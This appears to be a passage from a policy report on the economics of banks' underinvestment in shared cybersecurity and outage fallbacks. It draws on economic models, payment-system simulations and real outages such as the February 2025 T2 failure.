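Unlike the two-bank model, Anand and colleagues' 2022 model includes depositors, who may withdraw their money when a bank's systems fail. Several banks use the same digital platform, which has undiscovered flaws, and each bank divides a fixed budget between cybersecurity and its own back-up systems. Cybersecurity helps protect the platform for all the banks, while back-ups reduce the effect of an outage only on the bank that pays for them.

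The banks' contributions to cybersecurity combine as a geometric mean. For two banks, this is the square root of the product of their contributions, so contributions of 4 and 9 produce a common level of 6, and contributions of 0 and 13 produce 0. Anand and colleagues call this a weaker-link good. In a strict weakest-link good, contributions of 4 and 9 would produce only 4, and 5 of the second bank's 9 would add nothing.

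An attack of random strength then hits the platform. If the attack is stronger than the common level of security, the platform goes down for all the banks. The depositors' fund managers decide whether to withdraw the depositors' money. A bank with poor back-ups can fail because it cannot pay everyone at once, even if it could have repaid them all after the platform recovered.

Free-riding reduces what each bank spends on the platform. If ten banks contribute equally, an extra pound from one of them raises the common level by only 10p. All ten banks benefit from the 10p, but the bank that spent the pound considers only its own benefit. But fear of a run increases spending on keeping attackers out, because a bank that could lose its funding overnight has more to lose from a successful attack.

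As in the two-bank example at a cost of 15, there are two stable outcomes. In one, every bank expects the others to spend nothing on the platform, which would make its own spending there useless. Each bank therefore puts its whole budget into back-ups, and nobody defends the platform. In the other, all the banks contribute. A convener could help the banks move from the bad outcome to the better one, but free-riding continues even then, and dealing with it requires a rule.

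Anand and colleagues suggest several ways a regulator could get banks to spend more on protecting a shared platform. It could set a standard of care and punish banks that fall below it, known as a negligence rule. It could also require a minimum level of spending, as they think the cyber hygiene notices of Singapore's central bank do. Rules on liquidity, meaning how easily a bank can pay out when depositors leave, would work less directly. Fear of a run makes banks spend more on the platform, so a regulator can influence that spending by deciding how prone to runs a bank's funding may be. However, a rule that makes runs less likely also gives banks less reason to defend the platform.

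In the model, banks respond to stronger attacks by spending less on the platform and more on their own back-ups, because they expect the platform to fail more often. If banks respond to AI in the same way, they will spend less on their common defences just as attacks get worse. However, the model leaves out the platform supplier's own security spending, and a large cloud provider may do most of the work of securing the platform.

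*Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2026) changed a great deal before it appeared in a journal this May. The published version begins with one bank and an attacker, who compete to find flaws in the bank's systems. Money spent on security earns no return, so a bank that spends more is harder to break into but has less to fall back on after a successful attack. The bank spends too little on security if a panic among its creditors would cause it to fail, and too much if the losses alone would.

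The 2022 paper suggested almost the reverse, that a strong fear of runs could make banks spend too much. Part of the difference comes from the standard of comparison. The earlier paper's standard was the banks' combined profits, while the new one also counts the harm to payments and lending when a bank fails. The newer standard suits public policy better, but a model whose results change in this way is a weak basis for telling banks exactly how much to spend.

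In slides from a talk on the revised model, Anand, Duley and Gai (2024) said banks spend too much on security only if attacks are also cheap for the attacker. In that case, they recommended stress tests and business continuity plans. Otherwise, they preferred subsidies for security, better access to realistic attack tests, and negligence rules. AI is making attacks cheaper, which strengthens the case for stress tests and continuity plans.

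When several banks have the same IT supplier, the slides describe security as a best-shot good and conclude that the banks underinvest even more. The published version also allows for weakest-link goods. Regulators should concentrate on the most capable banks in the best-shot case and the most vulnerable in the weakest-link case.

### A theorem for a whole network

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve, have extended the argument to a network of any shape. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, their August paper, studies the risks of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as moving money. One of its theorems is about how much firms spend on preventing breaches.

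In the theorem, a breach at one firm can spread to the firms it is linked to, and from them to others. Each link passes on the same fixed fraction of the risk that reaches it. A firm can remove any share of the risk that starts with it, at a cost that rises with the square of that share.

Left to itself, a firm considers the risk it creates for itself, including any that spreads to others and comes back, but ignores the risk that stays with others. Suppose two banks are linked in both directions, and each link passes on half the risk. For every unit of risk that starts at bank A, A eventually bears 1.33 units and bank B bears 0.67. The best policy for the pair would be based on all 2 units, but A considers only its own 1.33, so it does two-thirds of what it should.

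The gap can be much larger for a supplier. Suppose a software company has links to ten banks, and trouble at the banks cannot spread back to it. If each link again passes on half of the risk, each unit of risk at the company creates another 5 units among the banks. The company considers only 1 of the 6 units and does one-sixth of the prevention that would be best for everyone. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that a regulator should base a firm's required level of prevention on its reach through the network as well as its own risk.

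In the model, every firm has the same costs, loses the same amount from a breach and starts with the same level of risk, and risks from different sources add up. The links between firms must also be weak enough for the total risk to stay finite. The listed assumptions limit contagion to one step, but the theorem includes contagion along every path.

The theorem's assumptions don't involve AI, so it would apply equally to banks that send each other spreadsheets. The gap grows with the number and strength of the links between firms, so AI agents would widen it if they connected firms more closely. In a simulation of 200 firms with about six outgoing links each, requiring the best level of prevention reduced the expected harm by 39%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the simulation's numbers for illustration, so the 39% is not an estimate for real banks.

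They also conclude that a convener could not solve this problem. In their model, each firm's best choice does not depend on what the others do, so there is no better stable outcome that a meeting could help them reach. The firms need a rule, or somebody has to cut the links between them.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that risks add up. Kunreuther and Heal instead assume that a bank can go down only once, so protection is worth less to a bank with a careless partner. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a careless partner adds to a bank's losses without changing the value of the bank's own protection. The difference hardly matters when breaches are rare, because a bank will almost never suffer two at once, but it matters more for a payment system in which one breach could easily stop everyone. A bank that is already offline has little more to lose from a second breach, so Kunreuther and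 Heal's assumption is more realistic there, and a trusted convener could do some good.

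## Why prepare for your own failure but not for everyone's?

Most of the models so far are about keeping attackers out. A bank must also decide how its customers would pay if an attack or a fault stopped a shared system anyway. The value of preparing for such an outage depends heavily on who else would be down.

Kashyap and Wetherilt (2019), in *Some Principles for Regulating Cyber Risk*, asked why firms would prepare badly when they have "clear and strong commercial interests" in protecting themselves. Those interests are real. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries but did not affect firms that had installed the latest Windows updates. Kashyap, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Wetherilt, of the Bank of England, still give four reasons why firms will do less than society would want.

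### Four reasons

A firm may prepare well for its own failure and still ignore how that failure could harm others, for example by making customers lose confidence in banks that are working normally.

Firms also pay nothing for adding to a shared exposure, because the price of a widely used program does not include the risk that its users will all fail together. The textbook answer is a tax on popular software, though Kashyap and Wetherilt see no obvious way to design one. Software companies make the exposure worse. Kopp, Kaffenberger and Wilson (2017), in *Cyber Risk, Market Failures, and Financial Stability*, describe them rushing to market ahead of competitors and giving little attention to security until a product dominates. By then many firms share its flaws.

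Recovery plans usually rely on outside help from specialist companies, consultants or government experts, which works as long as only one bank needs it. If three teams of specialists serve ten banks and one attack stops all ten, seven banks have to wait. Attackers can cause this deliberately by hitting several systems at once. Kashyap and Wetherilt suspect that managers do not think they should be expected to plan for a time when specialists are unavailable. Managers may also prefer to shut down a service completely even when they could keep part of it running by hand.

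Finally, firms hold back information. A bank could help its rivals close a security gap by telling them how intruders got in, but it fears for its reputation. Kopp and colleagues add that firms worry about higher insurance premiums and about customers giving up online services. They think this secrecy, which leaves everyone short of data on what attacks cost, is one reason firms underestimate the risk of very large losses. Supervisors need the same information, so Kashyap and Wetherilt argue that a firm should not automatically face a penalty or closer scrutiny for reporting weaknesses found in its own tests.

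Kashyap and Wetherilt argue from economic theory and do not measure any of these effects. In a footnote that is important for fallbacks, they say that once a "critical mass" of firms is down, keeping the others running probably brings little benefit.

If no other bank has a fallback, a bank that decides not to build one may be depriving society of very little. Suppose ten banks of equal size have customers who pay one another at random, and a payment goes through only if both customers' banks are working. With one bank working, 1% of payments go through. With five it is 25%, with nine 81%, and with ten 100%. The first bank to recover therefore restores 1% of payments, while the last restores 19%. Real payments are less random than this, and a very large bank could keep more of them going on its own.

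### Ten banks and a fallback

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, ten banks depend on the same payment system, which has a 1% chance each year of an outage that stops it. Each bank can buy a fallback for £4 million a year.

If only one of the ten banks has a fallback, it saves just £10 million in an outage, because its customers can pay each other but hardly anyone else. With a 1% chance of an outage each year, that saving is worth £0.1 million a year, so no board would pay £4 million for the fallback. But if all ten banks had fallbacks, an outage would cost society £5 billion less. That saving is worth £50 million a year, more than the £40 million that the ten fallbacks cost together.

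Now suppose nine banks have bought fallbacks. In an outage, the tenth would be the only bank unable to make payments. Losing customers and compensating those who stay would cost it £600 million. A 1% annual chance of that loss is an expected cost of £6 million a year, so the tenth bank buys a fallback too.

To compare the two situations fully, assume also that an outage costs each bank £50 million when all ten are down. Each bank's expected cost per year is then:

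| The other nine banks | If it buys a fallback | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None has a fallback | £4.4m | £0.5m |
| All have one | £4.0m | £6.0m |

The £4.4 million is the £4 million price of the fallback plus an expected loss of £0.4 million, which is 1% of £40 million. The remaining loss is £40 million because a lone fallback prevents only £10 million of the £50 million loss.

Either every bank buys or none does, and in both cases no bank wants to change its decision alone. Kopp and colleagues see the same pattern in security spending generally. Kunreuther and Heal's two banks also faced it when protection cost 15, but they were both better off if both protected themselves. Here, by contrast, each bank pays £0.5 million a year if no bank prepares and £4 million if they all do. The ten banks together save £35 million a year by doing nothing, mostly at the expense of shops and households.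 If a regulator called them to a meeting, they might all willingly agree to remain unprepared.

A rule would work better, and it might not have to cover every bank. Suppose the amount a fallback saves a bank in an outage rises in equal steps, from £10 million when none of the other nine banks has one to £600 million when they all do. A fallback pays for itself if it saves at least £400 million, which it does once six other banks have one. A regulator that made six banks buy fallbacks could leave the other four to buy their own voluntarily. It could later drop the rule, because no bank would want to be the first to give up its fallback, but the regulator would have to watch for all ten giving theirs up together.

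If AI doubles the chance of an outage to 2% a year, the ten fallbacks become worth £100 million a year to society, but a lone fallback is worth only £0.2 million a year to its owner. A board that expects its rivals to do nothing will still refuse to build one. The higher risk makes the rule easier to apply, though. A fallback now pays for itself if it saves £200 million in an outage, so a bank needs to see only three prepared rivals before building its own.

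### Failing in company

The gap between £10 million and £600 million depends mainly on whether customers can switch to another supplier. In *The Law and Economics of Resilience*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue that market penalties for unreliable firms are too weak, especially where customers have few other suppliers. They cite a study of NotPetya, malicious software that crippled the shipping company Maersk and others in 2017. Those firms' customers were harmed most where they had few alternatives. In a system-wide failure, customers have no alternative, so firms don't lose them to competitors.

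Bloomfield and Gordon also cite Anaïs Galdin's research on American shortages of injectable medicines. In Galdin's model, penalizing manufacturers for shortages would raise prices modestly and reduce shortages sharply. Medicines differ greatly from payments, but the case is useful because a penalty gives manufacturers a reason to prepare for shortages in which every supplier runs out and customers cannot switch to a competitor.

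A firm that keeps running while its rivals are down can take their customers, which economists call business stealing. The hope of doing so might make firms spend too much on resilience, because part of a firm's gain is its rivals' loss, so society gains less than the firm does. In a model by Gene Grossman and colleagues, this effect often outweighs the tendency to spend too little. Bloomfield and Gordon doubt that it does in practice, partly because governments tend to rescue the rivals, but they admit that nobody has a good estimate of the size of the underinvestment.

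The ten banks can also end up overspending. If the chance of an outage were 0.7% a year, the tenth bank would still spend £4 million on a fallback to avoid an expected loss of £4.2 million. Together, the ten fallbacks would then save society £35 million a year but cost £40 million. Much of the £600 million that the tenth bank fears losing would come from customers moving to another bank, which would badly hurt the bank but only inconvenience everyone else. Business stealing is probably stronger between Visa and Mastercard than between two banks on the same network, because a shop that takes both cards can switch immediately.

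Managers have other reasons not to mind failing alongside their competitors. Haldane (2009), in *Why banks failed the stress test*, described "keeping up with the Jones's" as a potent force before the financial crisis, when banks competed to show the highest returns. Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, also said that in good times power inside a bank moves from the people who manage risk to the people who take it. In the summer of 2007 Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, compared the credit boom to a dance that a bank had to join while the music played.

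One fallback would cost a large bank little relative to its profits, so the comparison with rivals probably matters more for blame than for cost. A chief executive whose bank alone is down has to explain why the others are working. If they are all down, the public already knows why from the news. Courts have sometimes taken the same view. In 1857 American courts held that a bank's refusal to pay out coin was not in itself proof of fraud when the refusal was general.

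### Losses a firm cannot pay

A firm can lose no more than it owns. If its failure does more damage than that, the people it harmed bear the rest, even when the law holds the firm fully liable. Economists who study accident law conclude that such a firm will take too little care and may also do too much of the risky activity.

Large banks in the ten-bank example could probably absorb a loss of £600 million, so the problem is more serious for small companies whose failure would do widespread damage. Suppose a payment processor has £20 million of capital and a 1% chance each year of failing and causing £2 billion of damage. A better back-up system would halve that chance and cost £150,000 a year. It would prevent an average of £10 million of damage a year. But the processor can lose only its £20 million, so the new system would save it an average of just £100,000 a year, which is less than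 the system costs, and the processor keeps the old one.

The liability rule can change whether the processor installs the better back-up system. Under strict liability, the rule just described, the processor pays for the damage however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it fell short of a required standard of care. If that standard includes the better system, installing it removes the processor's whole expected cost of £200,000 a year instead of half, so the processor spends the £150,000. But if the system cost £250,000, the processor would refuse under either rule, although society would still gain about forty times the price.

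In practice, a processor may not be liable to a shop whose customers could not pay, in which case it barely counts the shop's losses when weighing its own risks.

### When the authorities must rescue everyone

Moral hazard means taking more risk because somebody else will bear part of the cost. It becomes collective when firms take the same risks as each other because the authorities must rescue them all if they fail together.

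Acharya and Yorulmazer call this the "too-many-to-fail" problem. If one or two banks fail, healthy banks can buy them, and the owners of the failed banks get little. If many fail at once, there are too few healthy banks to buy them, and the regulator finds it best to bail out some or all of them. Banks that foresee this prefer to fail when the others do, so they take similar risks. If a regulator promised never to bail anyone out, nobody would believe it, because breaking the promise would be the sensible thing to do in a crisis.

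Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, find the same incentive in a model of how banks fund themselves. Each bank chooses how much short-term debt to take on. More debt lets it invest more, but in a crisis it will need new money quickly. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, but this makes borrowing cheaper for everybody, including firms with bad projects, and damages the central bank's credibility. The harm is much the same however many banks need help, so the central bank cuts rates only when many are in trouble. A bank that takes risks when few others do therefore gets no help, but when most banks take risks, a cautious one gives up profit for nothing.

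In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks that can choose how similar their risks are make them as similar as possible. Breaking large banks into smaller ones would not help in the model, because the central bank responds to the number of banks in trouble, not to the size of any one of them.

The same reasoning changes the sums for the ten banks. Assume they expect the government to cover all their losses whenever three or more of them are down:

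- If nobody has a fallback, an outage now costs the banks nothing. A bank that bought one alone would pay £4 million a year and still lose £40 million in an outage, because it would not qualify for help.
- A bank with six prepared rivals used to buy a fallback. Now it would be one of four banks down, so it would get help, and it doesn't buy.
- Eight rivals must be prepared before a bank buys, so the regulator's rule has to cover eight banks and not six.

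The result would be worse if banks expected help even when they failed alone. When nine of the ten banks have a fallback, the tenth buys one because it fears losing £600 million by failing alone. If it expects the government to cover more than a third of that loss, the fallback is no longer worth £4 million a year. Every other bank can make the same calculation, so all ten may end up without a fallback.

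Haldane had heard the argument from a banker. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, invited banks to discuss their stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe shock. The banks had tested only mild shocks, and the officials asked why. One banker said they had no incentive to test worse ones, because in a shock that severe the staff would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to step in to save the bank and others like it. Haldane recalled that the officials were appalled, but by 2009 he thought the banker had been "spot-on".

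The anecdote and both models are about banks running out of money, not outages. In an outage, a central bank can lend to a bank whose incoming payments have stopped and keep its own settlement system open late, but it cannot provide a working data centre. Managers who count on a rescue would still face days of angry customers. But a rescue can remove the financial part of the loss, which may be most of the loss for a bank whose systems are down along with everyone else's.

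The form of a rescue matters as well as its size. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, compare bailing out failed banks with helping healthy banks to buy them. According to Farhi and Tirole's summary, the two policies have similar effects after a crisis, but helping the buyers has better effects beforehand because it gives banks a reason to differ from one another.

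Something similar could in principle work for outages. Suppose the government promised £400 million to any bank that kept running while others were down. A lone fallback would then be worth £410 million in an outage, or £4.1 million a year, and every bank would buy one. If all ten were prepared, no bank would be down and the government would never have to pay.

Electricity regulators do something like this when they set higher prices for power delivered when it is needed most. But Kashyap and Wetherilt found it hard to think of an equivalent for cyber risk, since financial regulators do not control the prices in private contracts. The promise would also have to be believable, but a government might prefer during a national outage to spend the £400 million on the banks that had stopped operating.

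### Refusal or neglect?

Athey, Gandal and Moore (2025), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, describe a "disconnect" between what people say about catastrophic cyber failures and what they do. Few would dispute that such failures are a serious danger, or that AI makes attackers more capable, yet firms and policymakers do not act accordingly. Athey and her co-authors look to economic incentives for an explanation. They want policymakers to use incentives, well-designed regulation and digital public goods to make better security commercially worthwhile. A seminar summary of the paper lists unequal information as another problem to correct, and says the risk can be measured for individual products and firms. Such measurements would help with shared exposure, because a bank choosing software could see how many others would fail alongside it.

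The ten banks show how the disconnect can arise without anyone being insincere. A director can believe that an outage would be a national disaster and still vote against the fallback, because one bank's fallback would not prevent the disaster. Warnings will not change that vote, because if no other bank is prepared, the chance of an outage would have to reach 40% a year before the fallback paid for itself. The director is acting rationally for the bank, so a regulator who wants a different decision has to change the bank's costs or benefits, or the number of rivals that are prepared.

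Some refusals to prepare are mistakes. Haldane calls the tendency to underestimate rare events, especially those that last happened long ago, disaster myopia. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall it, and they treat chances below a certain point as zero. In the example, this error makes no difference when no bank is prepared, because refusing is the right choice anyway. But it matters to the tenth bank, which should buy a fallback if the chance of an outage is above about one in 150 a year. A board that treats a 1% chance as zero will save £4 million a year but expose the bank to an expected loss of £6 million a year.

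Haldane admits that disaster myopia can look like sensible learning, because each quiet year is some evidence that the risk is low. But that evidence is very weak. Suppose a board initially thinks the annual chance of an outage is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. After ten years without one, it should put the probability of the higher figure at 48%, down from 50%. Ten quiet years are likely in either case, so they give the board little reason to stop thinking about outages.

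Short records mislead experts as well. Before the financial crisis, the Financial Services Authority required banks to test themselves against a one-in-25-year recession. The worst fall in British output in the 25 years before 2007 was 1.4%, but in records going back to 1857 the average one-in-25-year fall was 3.8%. According to Kopp and colleagues, past attacks are an even worse guide to future ones because cyber risk changes so quickly. The new AI models add to the problem, since almost all of a bank's quiet years came before those models existed.

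A manager's refusal can also be rational for them even when it is wrong for the bank. If an outage has a 1% chance of happening each year, an executive who expects to stay three years has a 97% chance of leaving before one occurs. Cutting the fallback improves results in all three years, and a successor will probably deal with the consequences. Shareholders who plan to hold their shares for decades might decide differently if they saw the figures.

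If a board has considered a system-wide failure and decided not to prepare for it, it should be able to tell a supervisor who asks how likely it assumed the failure was, how much the bank would lose, and what it expected its rivals and the government to do. When the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority asked banks to work out the effects of a severe recession, some replied that a new test would take months, because they ran such tests only once a year for the regulator. Haldane concluded that those banks had been using stress tests to manage their regulators rather than their risks.

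## Do firms in fact prepare too little?

The ten-bank example used invented numbers, so it shows only that preparing too little could make sense for a firm. Whether real firms prepare too little depends on how much their failures harm others and what it would have cost to prevent that harm. Economists at the Federal Reserve have measured the part of the harm that spreads from bank to bank. There is much less evidence on preparation, partly because supervisors publish little about how individual banks perform in tests.

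### When a large bank stops paying

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) simulates an attack on a large American bank. It replays each day of Fedwire payments from 2018, when banks sent about $2.8 trillion a day, as if one of the five most active banks could send no payments. Those five banks send almost half of all payments by value.

The attacked bank can still receive money, because Fedwire credits its account at the Federal Reserve as soon as another bank sends a payment, but it can't send any out. For example, a bank that would normally end the day with $12 billion in its account, including $10 billion from the attacked bank, would end it with $2 billion. In the simulation, all the other banks make the payments they actually made that day, and a bank counts as impaired if its closing balance falls far enough below its usual level.

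An attack on one of the five impairs 6% of banks on average. Many of these are very large, so together they hold 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. The 38% estimate fell to 31% in the journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022).

Banks that notice missing payments may hold back their own. This hoarding makes the impairment only about 1% larger, but the withheld payments can add up to more than 2.5 times daily US GDP. Both can be true because a bank that hoards keeps its own balance up, and so may not count as impaired, while those it was due to pay go without. The other banks' shortfall grows from $122 billion after one day to $1 trillion by the fifth.

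Eisenbach and colleagues then used regulators' lists of which banks use which service providers. If a provider with several large and medium-sized clients fails, and all its clients stop sending payments at the same time, banks holding an average of 60% of assets are impaired. This figure may include the clients themselves, whereas the 38% excludes the attacked bank, so the two are not strictly comparable.

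Small banks can also impair large ones if they fail together. On 9% of days in 2018, some group of domestic banks with less than $10 billion of assets each could have done this to at least one of the largest banks. For banks with up to $50 billion, the figure was 40% of days. A small bank deciding how much to spend on security has little reason to consider this risk to other banks.

Some of the simulation's assumptions are harsh: the attacked bank sends no payments all day, and the Federal Reserve does nothing to help. An impaired bank is short of cash but not necessarily insolvent, and it could borrow. The simulation also measures the harm from a failure, not how well anyone had prepared for it. Eisenbach and colleagues judge that a dedicated back-up facility for core markets would probably cost an individual bank more than the bank would gain, so the public would have to provide it.

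### A real attack on a supplier

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) examines a real attack on a company that provided core services to more than 50 American banks and credit unions. The company took its systems offline for several days to limit the damage. Kotidis and Schreft keep its name and the dates confidential.

The provider's clients lost their automatic connection to Fedwire. They could still send payments through a website or by telephone, but usually only three per phone call. Kotidis and Schreft compared the clients with other banks paying the same recipients on the same day. On the first day, the attack cut the clients' payments by 33% in number and 46% in value.

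The clients normally sent only 0.7% of the value on Fedwire, so losing 46% of that disrupted about 0.32% of the total value. If the clients had had no other way to pay, the whole 0.7% would have stopped. Their contingency plans, with help from the Federal Reserve, therefore cut the disruption by more than half.

The plans worked slowly, however. Normally 93% of the clients sent at least one payment a day, but only 74% did on the first day of the attack. More than 6% sent nothing until the attack was over. To use the website or telephone, a bank needed advance authorisation and had to prove its identity with tokens and keywords.

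Banks that had never used the provider made up for the missing payments in different ways. Small ones with thin reserves were more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve, some larger ones borrowed in the market, and the very largest drew on their reserves. The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening, which let the provider's clients send about 6% more by value on the first day. Other banks caught up on their own payments during the extra hours, which helped stop the shortage from spreading further.

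This case partly supports both sides of the argument. The failure spread to banks with no connection to the provider, but the disruption was small and cheap plans reduced it. On the other hand, the website, the telephone line, the late closing time and the emergency loans were all public services. The banks were responsible for being ready to use them, and many were not. None had a second provider in reserve, because the providers' systems do not work together and each is expensive.

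It is also unclear which banks coped best. Kotidis and Schreft found in the 2023 version of their paper that a bank's size made almost no difference, but concluded in the published version (2025) that large banks performed better.

### The record of shared outages

Records of other shared failures are less complete, and few include both a duration and a cost. In 2023 a ransomware attack on one cloud provider caused outages at 60 American credit unions at once, according to Blueprint's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability*, which reproduces an International Monetary Fund analysis. In February 2024 an attack abruptly shut down Change Healthcare, which handles payments for American hospitals and pharmacies. Fliegelman and Stemp's *The Cyberattack on Change Healthcare* treats that attack as a lesson for finance because it disrupted payments across a whole industry.

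On 18 July 2024, an outage at Swift, the international bank messaging network, disrupted high-value payments in Europe for several hours. The Bank of England had more trouble than the European Central Bank (ECB), according to PYMNTS's *European Central Bank*. The next day, a faulty CrowdStrike update cost large American companies at least $5 billion, locked payroll providers' clients out of their systems and delayed some wages, as Tronco (2026) recalls in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*.

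Two more incidents this year hit firms through their suppliers. In February, a ransomware attack on BridgePay, an American payment processor, left some shops and local governments able to take only cash. In October, a Google Cloud outage caused problems for customers of Barclays, Bank of Scotland, HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*). A customer with accounts at two or three of these banks might have found that none worked properly.

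The best-documented failure is the outage of 27 February 2025 at T2, the euro area's RTGS system. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* explains that a critical hardware component failed at the same time as the mechanism meant to take over from it, which the manufacturer considered unprecedented. T2 was down for about ten hours, and T2S, which settles securities trades, for about eight.

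Technicians first blamed the database. They held off moving to the back-up site because, if they were right, the move would have copied the error there. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that the ECB opened an emergency channel in the meantime, but people had to enter every payment by hand. Only a few dozen went through on a day that would normally see hundreds of thousands. More than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly or poor, received their welfare payments late, and many Austrians received their salaries and pensions late.

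The timing was lucky, because millions more people were due their pay the next day, at the end of the month. Alistair Milne, a professor of financial economics, told Reuters that if the outage had lasted until then, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not yet arrived.

T2 still met its annual target in 2025, when it was available 99.8% of the time against a target of 99.7%. Availability is measured for a little over 16 hours a day on about 255 days a year, so the target allows roughly 12 hours of downtime, all of which could fall on one payday. An impact tolerance would be a better guide to the harm, because it applies to each disruption separately.

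The outage also shows how a shared failure can cost a firm less than a failure of its own systems. A firm that fails to deliver securities on time normally pays a cash penalty. The European Securities and Markets Authority said that regulators did not expect penalties for failures on 27 and 28 February, because the infrastructure was at fault, not the firms, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA statement on treatment of settlement fails* (2025). This was fair to the firms, but a bank whose own computers had broken down that day could not have counted on the same treatment.

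T2 had 43 incidents in 2025, of which only this one and another in November were serious. Körner (2026), in *Operational matters*, traces the November slowdown to a software update that was meant to make a log easier to read but used too much processing power. This summer a different software update caused two short outages, on 29 June and 6 July, and the second lasted about 40 minutes (Canepa and Khushi, 2026, *ECB payment system suffers second outage in a week*).

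RTGS systems elsewhere may be failing more often as well. Central banks reported an average of 2.2 unplanned outages in the past year, up from one in the previous survey, according to Central Banking's *Number of unplanned outages in RTGS systems doubles*. The comparison is weak because the 38 respondents to the latest survey may not be the same central banks as the 40 in the previous one, and a few bad systems could account for the rise. If one central bank had 40 of the roughly 84 outages, the other 37 would average only 1.2.

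The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report major technology incidents. The European Supervisory Authorities published the first full set of results in June, in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Firms reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025. Almost a third began with a third party, such as a technology supplier, an infrastructure provider or another financial firm. Two thirds caused little or no disruption to customers and transactions, which the Authorities see as a sign that firms usually contain their incidents well.

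We can't count shared failures from these figures, because every affected firm files its own report and one failure at a supplier can produce dozens. Reports jumped in February because of T2 and in April because of the blackout in Spain and Portugal. A mild incident also doesn't prove that a firm prepared well, since the firm may have been lucky with the timing.

### What tests and exercises have found

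Tests should reveal more than outages, because the tester chooses the disruption. In 2024 the ECB asked 109 banks how they would respond to and recover from an attack that had got past their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. It concluded that the banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them. In 2022 the Bank of England ran a test based on an attack that corrupted retail payment data. It found that firms might be unable to complete payments by the end of the day after such an attack, and that hurrying to restart could make matters worse.

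Neither authority published results for individual banks, so outsiders cannot tell how many fell short or how badly. The ECB's scenario also concerned each bank's own systems, so the test is better evidence about failures that firms already have good reason to prepare for.

Risk managers at an industry conference described an outage at a major financial market infrastructure as the greatest resilience challenge for banks, according to *FMIs pose greatest challenge for operational resilience tests*, a report on the trade site Risk.net. One gave Visa and Mastercard as examples of the central services that worried them. They wanted regulators and the industry to run large exercises together. This fits the theory that no bank has much reason to prepare for such an outage alone, but it also fits the simpler explanation that one bank cannot rehearse the loss of Visa on its own.

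The best evidence of poor preparation concerns the operators. T2's predecessor and its sister systems had five serious incidents in 2020. An independent review found 40 problems, 17 of them high priority, according to BTW Media. The problems included weak continuity planning and poor testing of the switch to back-up systems. The central banks drew up 155 remedies and had completed all but one by July 2025. An ECB official told Reuters that an overhaul of the payment system and of crisis management had finished shortly before the February 2025 outage.

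A central bank has no shareholders or competitors, so the incentives that discourage a commercial bank from preparing cannot explain these failings. Ordinary mistakes and the difficulty of testing a system that must run every working day probably explain more. The 2025 outage is harder to attribute to neglect, because the failed hardware had back-ups. But switching to the second site took most of a day, and the emergency channel was far too slow to replace T2.

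The banks that use T2 also had something to learn, and one follow-up action was to remind them which payments the emergency channel accepts and in what order. Körner also announced a live trial for 11 March 2026, in which the most important banks had to send real payments through the channel. The trial is more useful than a questionnaire because banks have to use the channel, not just describe a plan. But it tests only a small number of critical payments, and most of the public's payments would have to wait in an emergency.

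### The sceptics

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, published a general objection in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*. The paper argues that analysts see an externality and wrongly infer that the market has failed. It also argues that market failures in cybersecurity are much smaller than they look, and that naive regulation could easily do more harm than good.

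An externality can lead to too little protection, but only when a firm turns down protection that would be worth its cost to everyone together. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-bank model, a breach at one bank would harm the other, but when protection costs 5, each bank protects itself whatever the other does. The externality doesn't change either bank's decision.

The 38% in the New York simulation does not prove that large banks prepare too little, because a bank that cannot make payments for a day would itself suffer badly, and fear of that may be enough to make it spend as much on preparation as society would want. The sceptics' argument is weaker for a small supplier with many large clients, because the supplier can lose only its own capital, while its clients and their customers can lose far more.

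A second service provider was not worth its price to any of the client banks in the attack that Kotidis and Schreft studied. It was probably not worth the price to society as a whole either, because the attack disrupted about 0.32% of payments and the Federal Reserve's services were available as a fallback. The banks were therefore probably right not to buy one. A second provider might be worth its price to society if the first one's clients sent a third of all payments.

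Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about T2. He told Reuters that it might not be possible to build a payment system that never fails, and that building one might cost more than putting up with a few hours' delay. That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it does not justify a back-up channel that handles a few dozen payments when banks need hundreds of thousands.

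Danielsson (2026), an economist at the London School of Economics, raises a different doubt in *Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that firms contain most cyberattacks, which can be costly but do not cause financial crises. In his view, an attack becomes systemic when it hits a financial system already under stress, as in October 2008 or March 2020. People who would otherwise treat a missing payment as a technical fault may then take it as evidence that the bank is insolvent, and the officials who would normally respond are already busy.

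Danielsson sets a higher bar for a system-wide failure than this report does. Customers who cannot buy food for three days have suffered a serious failure even if no bank is in danger of collapse. Still, his argument limits what one can claim from the outages since 2023, because none of them set off a financial crisis. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) write in *When It Rains, It Pours* that no cyberattack had yet triggered a systemic event.

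Their own figures support him on timing. They repeated the simulation for 2020 and found that an attack on one of the five largest banks would have done about 50% more damage in late February and early March than in the rest of the year. Payments grew and became more concentrated in the largest banks as the pandemic frightened investors. The simulated damage began to fall in the second week of March, when the Federal Reserve supplied more money to the banking system.

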